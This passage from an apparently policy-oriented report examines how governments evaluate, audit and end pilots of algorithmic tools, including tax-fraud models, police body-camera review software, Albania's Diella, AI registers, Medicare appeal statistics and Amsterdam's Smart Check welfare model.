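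*Is Model Accuracy Enough* (Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the model in an Indian state that it does not name. The paper reports that the model identified non-existent firms accurately, both in simulations and when inspectors visited the firms it flagged. The researchers also left a random group of suspicious firms uninspected for comparison. Inspections did not significantly increase either the cancellation of fraudulent registrations or the recovery of tax relative to this group.

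The project would have looked very successful without the withheld group, which inspectors did not visit. Suppose inspectors visit 100 flagged firms and find that 80 do not exist, and the department then cancels 60 registrations. If the department also cancels 58 out of 100 registrations in the withheld group, perhaps because bogus firms stop filing returns and clerks strike them off, the visits have added only about two cancellations.

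Barwahwala and colleagues blame selection bias and the difficulty of fitting the model into the department's existing procedures. A model trained on firms that officials have already caught may be best at finding the kind they would catch anyway. The International Growth Centre adds that the model's training data only roughly matched the violations officials could legally act on, and that audit teams lacked the resources to follow up. Officials could therefore be unable to act even when the model was right about a firm.

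Even a prompt cancellation may recover little, because a shell company has few assets and its customers have the money. Ecuador's tax authority pursued the customers. According to the International Growth Centre, it identified firms that had used fake suppliers, and within three months those firms had made back payments of $20.6 million, an increase of 81 percent. A warning can be enough to make a genuine business pay, because it has a bank account and something to lose.

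### Restaurant inspections in Boston

Boston tested whether more sophisticated software would lead to better choices of restaurants to inspect. *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019) compared three methods: inspectors' own judgement, as before; a simple algorithm based on each restaurant's average number of past violations; and a random forest, a more complex algorithm that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

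Both algorithms predicted violations substantially better than the existing method, but decisions did not improve. The published version, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), reports that inspectors often overrode the recommendations, partly to serve other aims of the department, without improving outcomes overall. A simple spreadsheet average was already a useful guide, so the city had little reason to pay for a better model until its inspectors followed the one it had.

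These inspectors behaved quite differently from the reviewers in most experiments on machine advice, who tended to accept too much of it. Workload may explain some of the difference. An official can confirm a recommendation to stop a benefit without reading the file, but an inspector who follows a ranking may have to travel across the city.

Taking the choice away from staff can make performance worse, as it did at an environmental enforcement agency in Peru. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) found that when automated assignment of cases replaced assignment by managers, the share of cases completed on time fell by 5 percentage points, because managers had been giving the complex cases to experienced analysts. Automatically suggested completion dates, which the researchers tested separately, raised timely completion by about 4 points.

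Predictions can also influence officials who are free to disagree with them. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, evaluated 4,752 child-protection referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, in the United States. Supervisors who saw a risk score alongside the usual records arranged more services and foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities widened. Some of the fall may have occurred because children had left home, but the score evidently changed what supervisors did. Supervisors had to decide every referral, whereas a restaurant inspector can fail to visit a flagged kitchen without ever making a decision about it.

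### Draft disability decisions

Software that checks officials may send its warnings to the same official who made the mistake. The US Social Security Administration uses a tool called Insight for decisions on disability benefits at the hearing and appeal stages. According to Social Security Administration (2024), Insight analyses the text of a decision and other case data, and alerts the adjudicator to possible problems in real time. She can then fix them before the case goes to a colleague or the claimant.

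Suppose a draft decision accepts that a claimant cannot lift more than ten pounds but refuses benefits because she could work in a warehouse. A check of this kind could catch the contradiction within seconds, sparing the claimant a year of appeals and the adjudicator a reversal. That may help to explain how such a tool came into use despite the widespread scepticism of data analytics that *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) mentions.

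The arrangement corrects errors well but provides little accountability. A claimant who receives a refusal would not usually know that the adjudicator had dismissed a warning about it. Text analysis can also miss a decision that is consistent but wrong about how much pain the claimant is in. The agency could test the tool's value in a randomised trial and give the body that hears appeals a record of dismissed warnings. Adjudicators might then resist the tool, or change sound drafts just to clear the warnings.

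### Police body-camera recordings

Body cameras record far more than police supervisors can watch. The American company Truleo sells software that analyses transcripts of the recordings and rates officers' conduct. In WBHM's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos*, the police chief of Alameda, California, looks up a traffic stop that the software rated highly professional, partly because the officer quickly explained the reason for the stop. ProPublica reported that police in Paterson planned to use Truleo to review all their footage and detect events such as pursuits, frisks and uses of force.

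MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better* (2024) judged that programs using AI to review body-camera footage were doing little to change police culture. *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026) reports more favourable, though uneven, results from randomised trials in two large US agencies. The reviews significantly reduced substandard conduct in one agency, which was under a consent decree, a reform agreement that a court enforces. In the other agency, which had no external oversight, officers had more interactions that were highly professional. Two agencies are too few to show whether the decree caused the difference.

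*AI, body-worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers* reports a smaller trial in two Arizona police departments, Apache Junction and Casa Grande, in which researchers randomly assigned officers to Truleo or a control group for six months. Officers with Truleo were more likely to receive high professionalism ratings, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in Apache Junction. It also fell in some analyses that combined the departments, but those results were sensitive to corrections for testing many outcomes.

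Truleo's own software produced the professionalism ratings in Arizona, so they are a doubtful measure of its success. An officer who learns to recite a reason for every stop will score better whether or not the reason is good. Use of force and complaints are more convincing outcomes because they do not depend on the software's ratings.

Aurora, Colorado, let its one-year, $250,000 contract for Truleo's review software lapse before The Denver Post reported the results. Profanity, insults, threats and other inappropriate language had fallen by 57 percent among 220 officers over six months of automated review. The figure may overstate the software's effect if officers were already improving, but the city could have judged that more easily before the contract ended.

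Police forces also decide who sees the results. A chief who reads an officer's unflattering rating may do nothing about it, and the person the officer insulted may never hear of it. Outsiders who obtain the recordings can use similar tools to more effect. In 2023 Jessa Nicholson Goetz, a defence lawyer in Wisconsin, was preparing for a trial when her co-counsel noticed discrepancies in the lead investigator's records of his camera use. She asked for the footage and received 40 hours of it. According to MIT Technology Review, AI helped find evidence for a motion to dismiss the case over "institutional bad-faith actions" by the police. The motion went to a judge, who could question the police's account and end the prosecution.

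Researchers have also applied AI to recordings from New York. The University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* reports troubling patterns in officers' encounters with the public. The researchers suggest that oversight teams could use such tools to decide which footage to watch first. A civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, recommends independent tests of the claimed benefits and democratic approval before a police force adopts such a system. Both steps would reduce a department's power to choose its own overseer and keep the findings to itself.

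### China's Zero Trust

Officials under investigation for corruption have a stronger reason to resist monitoring than officers monitored for swearing at drivers. *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* (Chen, 2019) describes an experimental system that cross-referenced large databases to assess the work and personal lives of millions of Chinese government employees. Although the authorities had restricted it to 30 counties and cities, it had helped to catch 8,721 officials. Officials were resisting it, and some places had reportedly switched it off.

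This account rests on a single newspaper report, which Futurism's *Did it work too well* repeats without adding independent evidence. The original report's headline suggests that Zero Trust was too efficient for its own good. That is plausible, but the system may instead have accused too many innocent people. A researcher who had worked on it said it was right in most cases but poor at explaining how it reached its conclusions, so a person had to work closely with it and make the final decision.

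The number of officials caught is not enough to judge the system, because it leaves out false alarms. If the system screened a million honest employees and wrongly flagged 1 percent of them, it would produce 10,000 false accusations, more than the 8,721 officials it reportedly helped to catch. Without the false-alarm rate, an outsider can't tell whether someone who switches off such a system is protecting thieves or innocent employees.

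China has since continued to use AI against corruption. Kam (2025), in *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive*, describes both efficiency gains and ethical concerns. The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding* reports new guidelines on using AI in public tenders, and a case in Zhejiang province in which AI flagged several projects. Investigators found that a manager of state assets had taken bribes to pay off members of the bid review committees. That account comes from the state broadcaster, which had an incentive to choose a success. The committees could not turn the tool off because an anti-corruption agency was using it to check other officials, but the public has no comparable way to check the agency.

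### Albania's Diella

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI system with no record in the job, as a member of his cabinet that would oversee all public procurement. He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption" (Tirana Times, *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis*, 2025). A week later Diella appeared on a screen in parliament as a woman in traditional dress and gave a speech about helping people, not replacing them (Fortune, 2025). Diella still has the same actor's face, although other people may write its scripts (DW).

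Since January 2025, Diella had guided citizens through the government's online services, from tax payments to licence renewals, according to BusinessDay. That much simpler work provides little evidence of whether software can detect when three bidders have agreed their prices in advance, or when an official has written a specification only one firm can meet. Albania could have tested these abilities in shadow mode, or on past tenders in which courts had found corruption.

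Rama planned for AI to do more than advise. Tirfax News reported his announcement that AI would power 95 percent of the procurement process. The system, developed with Microsoft, was to be fully operational by the end of 2026 and eliminate human contact at nearly every stage. This would make it harder to bribe a clerk, but people would still decide what the state needs to buy and how the software should score the bids. A corrupt official could move to either task. Brojka (2026) argues in *AI in public Procurement* that governments must have a legal and policy framework for responsible use.

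The threat of losing her job or being prosecuted gives a human minister a reason to act properly, but it has no effect on Diella. Rama appointed Diella and made the promises about it, so he is the obvious person to answer for it. Members of parliament can question him, but they would need the software's record on past tenders.

The government also plans to give AI assistants to some of the members of parliament who question it. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes 83 assistants for individual members, which the government expects to have running by the end of 2026. They are to transcribe sessions, summarise what members missed and suggest responses in debates. A member who relied on one while questioning Rama about Diella would be taking advice from a system that Rama's government had provided.

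DW reports that, since its appointment, Diella has won an international honour, for which it was selected from more than 1,500 submissions in February 2026, and that the actor whose face it uses has filed a lawsuit. She said she had sometimes worried about what her digital double would say. Neither event shows whether procurement is cleaner. Better evidence would be more firms bidding for each contract, or the state paying less for comparable goods.

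### Who can switch off an overseer

Rama's government awards the contracts that Diella is supposed to oversee, and it can change or remove Diella. Aurora, too, had the power to end the automated review of its own police. When the people being overseen, or their superiors, can shut a system down, it is most likely to survive where it causes them the least trouble. Suppose ten counties adopt an anti-corruption system and the five most corrupt turn it off. The remaining five will report few cases, and an observer who sees only their results may conclude that corruption is rare.

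Someone must still be able to stop a bad automated oversight system, and the people it checks are often the first to know about its faults. Senegal's inspectors, for example, seem to have had good reason to doubt many of the formula's choices. People subject to these checks should be able to challenge a flag and present evidence against the whole system, but another body should decide whether to end it. That body could be the court for a police force under a consent decree, or, for procurement software, an audit office that reports to parliament and has its own access to the records.

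Controlling whether an oversight system is switched on is not enough if the people it oversees can avoid it while it is running. A police officer can leave a camera off, an adjudicator can dismiss an alert, and a tax inspector can leave a file unopened. Such avoidance is easy to miss. Researchers discovered the 17-point gap in Senegal only because they could compare the complete list of planned audits with the audits that took place, which an agency that records only completed inspections could not do.

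Agencies could keep a full list of the cases the software flags and require staff to give a short reason for each one they skip. An outside auditor could then have a random sample of the skipped cases examined. If most were harmless, the inspectors' judgement would deserve more weight in the next version of the software. If the sample contained serious violations, the auditor would have grounds to ask the inspectors responsible why they had skipped those cases.

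## Registers, impact assessments, appeals and audits

An auditor cannot ask why inspectors skipped a case that software flagged unless she knows the software exists. People outside a project mostly learn about such software, or challenge it, through public registers, impact assessments, appeals and audits. These differ in what information they provide, who sees it and what anyone can do with it.

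### What registers leave out

A register is a public list in which agencies describe the AI systems they use. Listing a system does not oblige the agency to do anything further, so a journalist who finds a worrying one still has to file a records request, and a legislator still has to question the minister.

Canada published its first government-wide register in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 systems in it, from 42 federal departments and agencies. They counted basic facts, such as who built each system and whether it used personal information. They also coded the descriptions by hand, using a framework that covers the algorithm, the office procedures around it and the discretion of the staff who use it. They treated missing information as a finding.

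Most entries described what the software could do and how much work it would save. They rarely explained how staff learned to use it or how officials should treat its output, and many did not mention that it could be wrong. About a quarter did not specify whether the system used personal information. There is a serious omission in the border agency's entry for SSAName3, which flags high-risk travellers and goods. The tool draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but the entry barely describes how officers review its flags. A traveller who was searched could not tell from the entry whether a flag requires officers to search or only suggests it.

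The register also has no entry named Chinook, a much-criticised tool that the immigration department uses to process visa and permit applications. The department may have left it out deliberately or listed it under another name. Either way, an applicant who has heard of Chinook cannot look it up.

Das and colleagues argue that such a register can institutionalise the appearance of accountability, because the government can point to a published list while the people affected still cannot contest a decision. They read the entries but did not study the systems in use, so they can show that the public cannot find out whether officers are trained, but not that officers lack training. They also did not measure agreement between independent coders, though this matters little for plain omissions, which any reader can confirm. Their claim that the accountability is only an appearance is harder to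 prove, since a thin entry can still give a critic a place to start. The researchers were able to see from the register, for example, that Microsoft supplied 46 of the systems.

Canada has more than 200 federal departments and agencies, and the register does not show whether those missing from it use no AI or have not reported their use. US rules are better on this point because OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* requires an agency that uses no AI to publish a notice saying so.

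Once an algorithmic tool is live or in a public pilot, British departments publish a record of how and why they use it, following a template called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. There were 33 records in January 2025 and 59 in May, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). *Designing transparency for government AI* (2026) reports a total of 125. By then the government had met its target of publishing a record for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025, though the target excluded the public bodies attached to those departments. Nobody can calculate what share of tools the 125 records cover, because no single mandatory mechanism counts every AI tool in operation, as a minister conceded in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments*.

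The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, had criticised the slow start. Its report *Use of AI in Government* (2025) also found that the technology department had no systematic way to gather and share lessons from pilots. In a survey the committee cited, 70 percent of government bodies were piloting AI or planning to. If one department's trial fails and nobody passes on the results, another department may pay to repeat it, and a second group of claimants may suffer the same errors. The committee told the technology department to start collecting pilots' evaluations and to report back on transparency within six months. According to *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (Public Accounts Committee, 2026), the department has postponed most of its deadlines for acting on the report from early 2026 to the autumn or later. The committee could require officials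 to explain the delay but had no power to make them complete the work.

Government Digital Service's *Working in the open* reports that in March 2026 officials assessed how well the records increase public understanding and trust. Trust is a doubtful goal for a register, since an accurate record of a bad system ought to reduce it. Counting how often people use a record to question a decision would be a better test.

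### The April 2026 deadline for impact assessments

An impact assessment matters more than a register entry, because a US agency must stop using a deployed high-impact system without one. The assessment's main readers are the agency's own reviewers and the official who accepts the risk.

The public sees little of this. In the inventory of AI uses, an agency answers multiple-choice questions about whether it has tested the system and completed an assessment, and describes the potential impacts in its own words. It does not have to include the assessment or the test results. OMB requires these answers only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so although pilots must appear in the inventory, readers learn less about their safeguards than about those of established systems. Canada requires agencies to publish the results of their assessments, but Das and colleagues cite a study that found public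 assessments for only 4 percent of 303 automated tools.

US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the minimum practices to their high-impact uses or end those uses. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. The table gives the main responses, and some agencies appear more than once.

| Response | Agencies |
|---|---|
| Reported full compliance | Labor; Veterans Affairs, for 90 deployed uses |
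| Retired a use or moved it back to pre-deployment | Veterans Affairs (four uses); State (one) |
| Listed a high-impact use with safeguards unfinished or missing | NASA; State; Environmental Protection Agency |
| Reclassified a use as not high-impact | Energy (two uses); Environmental Protection Agency (one) |
| Published an inventory without risk levels | General Services Administration |
| Had identified no high-impact uses | National Science Foundation; Nuclear Regulatory Commission; Small Business Administration |
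| Posted no update and did not reply | Homeland Security; Justice; Health and Human Services; Commerce; Transportation |

These are the agencies' own accounts, but outsiders could sometimes check them. NASA told reporters that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that it was still developing monitoring protocols and had not completed an independent review. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses.

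Nobody could make such a comparison for the agencies that posted no update, which included Justice and Homeland Security. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reported that these two had the most high-impact uses after Veterans Affairs. Homeland Security's include Mobile Fortify, an app agents use to photograph people and match the images against a database. The department had been partly shut down for more than fifty days, but agencies had known about the deadline for a year. It may have put the safeguards in place without reporting them, but people whose faces agents have scanned cannot tell whether it did.

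### Correcting a label or escaping the rules

The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot products at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which exempted them from the minimum practices. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Agencies across the government listed about 3,600 uses, 12 percent of them high-impact. They listed another 110 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be.

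Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher who analysed the inventory, told FedScoop that many agencies justified such decisions by saying the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. She considers that definition extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks the phrase confuses some officials and gives others a loophole. AI usually informs a person's decision, so it can be hard to tell whether it is the principal basis. Friedler finds it much easier to tell whether the AI is part of the decision at all.

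Reclassifying a system corrects a mistake if the system never affected people in the way its original label implied. An assistant that laboratory staff use to tidy meeting notes does not need an appeals process, and providing one would take attention away from riskier systems. NASA identified three uses as potentially high-impact, then assessed them and decided that they did not meet the criteria. If the assessment was sound, the process worked as it should.

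The change is evasion if the software keeps doing the same work for the same people and the agency has only redescribed the official's role. The housing agency in the rent support example could claim that its official makes every decision. That claim is credible if she corrects 80 percent of the errors that the agency plants among her cases, but if she corrects only 10 percent, the software is deciding in practice. The date of the change is weaker evidence, because an agency that checks its list carefully just before a deadline will also find honest mistakes.

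The same reasoning applies when an agency moves a system back to pre-deployment. The people it might have harmed are safe for now if the agency has stopped using it on real cases, but not if staff still consult it and only the register entry has changed.

Outsiders can notice any of this only if they can follow a system from one inventory to the next. OMB gives each use an identification number for tracking, but lets agencies delete the numbers from the inventories they publish. Without the number, a system whose name and label both change can look like one retired system and one new one. Agencies could prevent this by publishing the number, the previous label and the reason for the change.

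### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A person who appeals supplies the facts of her own case and can win a new decision. Appeal statistics can be misleading as a measure of the whole system, though critics often use them that way. The figures for private Medicare plans are an example.

The inspector general of the US health department studied requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after a hospital stay. According to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), nineteen insurers refused 12 percent of these requests in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the refusals they reconsidered. Because the 95 percent covers only reconsidered refusals, it does not show what share of all the refusals were wrong.

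Suppose the insurers receive 10,000 such requests. At these rates they refuse 1,200, patients appeal 216 of the refusals, and the insurers reverse 205. Nobody appeals the other 984. Let a be the share of refusals that people appeal, v the share of appeals that succeed, and u the share of unappealed refusals that were wrong. If every reversal corrects an error and every failed appeal concerned a correct refusal, the share of all refusals that were wrong is

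av + (1 − a)u = 0.171 + 0.82u.

The appeal statistics supply a and v but contain no information about u. The table shows the results for several values of u.

| Unappealed refusals that were wrong (u) | Wrong refusals in total | Share of the 1,200 refusals | Share of the 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 205 | 17% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 304 | 25% | 3.0% |
| 50% | 697 | 58% | 7.0% |
| 95% | 1,140 | 95% | 11.4% |

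The reversal rate equals the error rate among refusals only if people who did not appeal had cases as strong as those who did. Even then, just over one in ten of all decisions would be a wrongful refusal. The total error rate could be higher, since it would also include wrongful approvals.

Doctors probably appeal the refusals they expect to overturn, which would make the unappealed cases weaker. But some patients with strong cases are too ill or confused to appeal, or do not know how. When Medicare's administrators audited 140 contracts with insurers in 2015, they found incomplete or incorrect refusal letters in 45 percent of them, according to HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Appeal Outcomes and Audit Findings Raise Concerns* (2018). An insurer could lower its appeal rate by writing worse letters. A low appeal rate, such as the 1,838 appeals from 2.4 million refusals under eighteen contracts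 in 2016, is therefore weak evidence that patients were content with the refusals.

A reversal does not always mean that the original refusal was a mistake. The doctor may have added a missing document. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) suggests another reason: insurers may reverse refusals early to protect their public quality ratings, which suffer if they uphold a refusal and an independent reviewer then disagrees. Reversal rates also differ greatly between services. For long-term care hospitals, patients appealed 36 percent of refusals, and insurers reversed only 36 percent of those.

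The uncertainty is greater when few people appeal. From 2014 to 2016, patients and providers appealed about 1 percent of refusals, and insurers reversed 75 percent of those. By the same formula, the share of all refusals that were wrong could have been anywhere from under 1 percent to over 99 percent. Of the reversals, 82 percent concerned payment for care that patients had already received. The June letter to CMS from Rep. DelBene's office (2026) nevertheless cited the 75 percent figure for "denied prior authorization requests", which readers could easily take to mean every refused treatment.

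A random sample of refusals avoids the problem because it includes people who never complained. For HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, experts reviewed the files of 250 treatment requests that fifteen of the largest insurers had refused in one week of June 2019, and physicians also read the medical records in some cases. The inspector general estimated that 13 percent of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that insurers reversed more than 80 percent of appealed refusals in 2019. Using that reversal rate as the error rate would have overstated the share of wrongful refusals about sixfold.

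Insurers refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. If 13 percent of those requests were for care that Medicare covers, that would be more than 500,000 refusals.

High reversal rates are most useful for deciding where to investigate. The inspector general found that one contractor, naviHealth, handled half of the nursing facility requests and refused 14 percent of them, and that insurers reversed 97 percent of its refusals on appeal. Insurers and their contractors also refused 40 percent of requests for people who already lived in nursing homes, against 11 percent for everyone else. These figures justify reviewing the case files, though they don't prove that the refusals were wrong.

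In Medicare's WISeR pilot, appeal figures would be even less informative, because doctors can appeal only after Medicare has denied the bill. Besides appeal rates, the June letter sensibly asked CMS for the share of refused requests that ended in a paid claim and the share that vendors reversed after speaking to the doctor.

### Who can audit a pilot

An auditor can choose which cases to examine, including those of people who never learned that software was involved. What she can achieve depends on whom she works for, what she can see and whether anyone has to act on her findings.

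| Auditor | Independence | Access | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewer | Low, because she works for the agency running the system | Staff and data, and code if the vendor shares it | Can advise, but managers decide |
| Inspector general | Moderate, as part of the department but separate from its programmes | Departmental records and individual case files | Can demand documents but not order changes |
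| Legislature's audit office | High, because it reports to the legislature | Government records | Can demand documents, then relies on the legislature |
| Court | Highest | Whatever the parties file or the judge orders them to produce | Can order disclosure, a new decision or an end to the practice |

Internal reviewers can find a fault before launch, when it is easiest to fix, but the agency can proceed without their review. NASA was using its high-impact system before the independent review was complete. The Department of Energy waived independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos, though it did disclose the waiver.

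The National Audit Office, Britain's equivalent of the GAO, describes itself in *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) as independent of government and the civil service. The report led to an inquiry by the Public Accounts Committee, which questioned officials in public about the findings and made the recommendations that the technology department is now late in carrying out.

Inspectors general also depend on others to act on their recommendations. CMS accepted all three recommendations in the 2018 report on private Medicare plans. HHS OIG lists one as implemented in 2020 and another, to oversee insurers with extreme appeal or reversal rates more closely, as implemented in August 2024. It still lists the third, to tell patients about insurers' serious violations, as open. When the inspector general made three more recommendations in June 2026, CMS neither agreed nor disagreed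 with them. A one-year pilot could end long before an agency acted on such recommendations.

Regulators can impose penalties themselves, though these are sometimes small. After its 2015 audits, CMS fined nine insurers a total of $1.9 million and barred two others from enrolling new members until they corrected their violations. One fine of $314,100 covered 2,094 wrongly refused payment requests, or $150 each. The bar on new members was probably the greater deterrent, since it lasted at least seven months.

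Courts have the strongest powers, but they must wait for someone to sue. Judges also have to understand the system well enough to rule on it. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) quotes Justice John Paul Stevens, who said while the Supreme Court was considering *Chevron*, a technical case about emissions, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A judge faced with a statistical model has at least as much reason to defer to the agency.

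### A dossier for courts and auditors

Caputo proposes that agencies keep a "Model and System Dossier" on each AI system they use in official actions. The dossier would document the system's purpose, how the agency evaluated and monitors it, and its versions. It would be part of the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons that a court examines when someone challenges an agency.

In the rent support example, the tenant's lawyer could learn from the dossier which version of the software assessed her and whether the agency had ever tested it on irregular income. An auditor could see whether the vendor had reported the fault over back wages and how long the agency took to respond. Neither a register entry nor the tenant's own appeal provides this information.

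Caputo also wants agencies to go through a formal process before any change to a model that in effect amends the rule they are applying. Doctronic might then have to justify an update that made its software more likely to approve renewals, which Utah's agreement does not require it to do. Much would depend on which changes required the process, because vendors update their products constantly and most changes are trivial.

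The third part of the proposal is "deference to audit". Judges would check whether an agency had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and defer to it if it had, instead of deferring because of its expertise as they do now. This would require less of a judge than assessing the model herself.

One objection to the dossier is that agencies already produce too much paper. Caputo shares this concern and cites a US air quality standard, where changing one number took three years, 700,000 public comments and a 200-page explanation. The dossier should take less work than that for each decision, because one evaluation can serve thousands of cases. Caputo also expects AI to help judges and legislators search long records.

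A harder problem is that the agency would write the dossier. Canadian agencies wrote their own register entries and left out much of what a critic would want to know. A dossier could have the same gaps, especially about people. An agency might document the model thoroughly but never record how many errors its reviewers catch. If agencies could audit themselves, deference to audits would make this worse, because judges would still be deferring to the agency. Courts could defer only to audits by a body that the agency neither chose nor paid, and that drew its own random sample of cases, including cases nobody had appealed.

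## How pilots end: stopping, extension and expansion

An independent audit can show that a pilot is failing, but someone still has to end it. Ending it is easier if the organisers decided how to do so before the launch, because staff, vendors and ministers may all have reasons to continue by the end of the pilot.

### Preparing an exit in advance

A sunset clause ends a programme on a fixed date unless lawmakers renew it, so a pilot's supporters have to win a vote to keep it. That vote may be a formality. The USA Patriot Act of 2001 gave sixteen surveillance provisions an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent.

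In *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014), the public law scholar Sofia Ranchordás examines sunset clauses alongside experimental legislation. A sunset clause can apply to any law, including one that covers the whole country. An experimental law departs from the ordinary rules for a limited time and a limited group, so that lawmakers can evaluate the results before deciding whether to apply it to everyone. This means treating similar people differently, which normally needs a justification. Ranchordás argues that the need to learn can justify it if the experiment is properly limited and evaluated. She recognises that politicians also use temporary laws to win support for controversial measures. If they never intended to learn from the experiment, the people in it have lost their ordinary protections without good reason.

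Besides setting an expiry date, organisers can decide beforehand what result would justify renewal, as the law behind Medicare's WISeR pilot does with its test of spending and quality. The housing agency in the rent support example might commit to expanding the pilot only if officials using the software wrongly stopped support in fewer than 3 percent of renewals, and to ending it if they did so in more than 5 percent. A result in between would allow one further trial. Fixed criteria can miss unforeseen harms, so the person deciding needs some freedom to depart from them, but should have to publish the reasons.

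That person should not belong to the project team. The team knows the system best and its advice is valuable, but its members may have spent years on the work and may lose their jobs if the project ends. A minister who has already announced a national launch is not much more independent.

The agency must also keep enough staff to return to manual processing. Suppose twenty officials handle 1,000 rent support renewals a week, and the agency lets twelve of them go when the software arrives. If it later switches the software off, the remaining eight can handle only 400 a week. If hiring and training replacements took three months, about 7,800 tenants would be left waiting. The agency could avoid this by giving the twelve other work until it had decided the pilot's future, and by including their pay in the pilot's budget. The pilot would then save little money while it lasted, which is one reason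 agencies are reluctant to plan this way.

### Why pilots tend to continue

Officials who have spent half a million euros on a model cannot recover the money, so they should compare only the future costs and benefits of continuing and stopping. But they may feel that stopping would waste what they have spent. Stopping also makes the spending a visible failure, while an extension postpones that judgement. A contract can make stopping expensive if the agency owes the vendor for the remaining years or needs its help to retrieve records. Stopping is also harder once a government has promised savings and counted them in its budget, because ministers must then fill the gap.

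Requests for more evidence are the hardest of these pressures to resist because they are often reasonable. Most disappointing trials were too short, began late or took place in unusual conditions. But if a good result leads to expansion and a poor one to an extension, no result can end the pilot. Organisers can guard against this by deciding beforehand how many extensions they will allow and what they must learn from each one.

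### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019. The software was meant to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications go to investigators. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding a higher proportion of faulty applications. Investigators can demand bank records and make unannounced home visits. More than half of their investigations of applications find no wrongdoing. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained versions of the model and aggregate results from the city. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) republishes MIT Technology Review's account.

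The model calculated a risk score from fifteen characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefit claims. It learned from 3,400 past investigations. The city excluded gender, nationality and age, although other characteristics can act as substitutes for them.

The Participation Council, a fifteen-member committee that includes benefit recipients and their advocates, opposed the plan from the start. After its first meetings with the city in late 2021, the developers reduced the number of variables and dropped age. The committee was not satisfied and wrote in March 2022 that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end, and that the algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The committee could only advise, and the city went ahead.

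The city first ran the model on applications it had received between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
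| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |

The city judged fairness by the last row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on that measure, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the second row, because flags against them were more likely to be mistaken. The last row is the product of the first two rows, so the city could not make both measures of error equal as long as the model flagged the groups at different rates.

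The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the analysts retrained it, giving less weight to past cases in which a non-Western applicant had needed investigation and more weight to those in which one had not. They did the reverse for Western applicants. The gap almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. However, a gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not tried to correct, widened.

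In the live pilot, from June to August 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 applications, and its flags now led to real investigations. It flagged more people than caseworkers had but was no better at identifying applications that deserved scrutiny. The bias had also reversed, with women 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The magazine describes a caseworker reviewing each application in parallel, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers. If the model did replace them, the city could compare it only with the caseworkers' earlier record.

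The model probably flagged too many applicants because its threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, but caseworkers had flagged only about 7 percent of applicants. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 80 men, a 22 percent higher rate for women would mean about 98 wrongly flagged women. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 15 percent of the time. The city did not need to prove discrimination to stop the pilot, though, and Paul de Koning, who managed it, acknowledged that discrimination could not be definitely ruled out.

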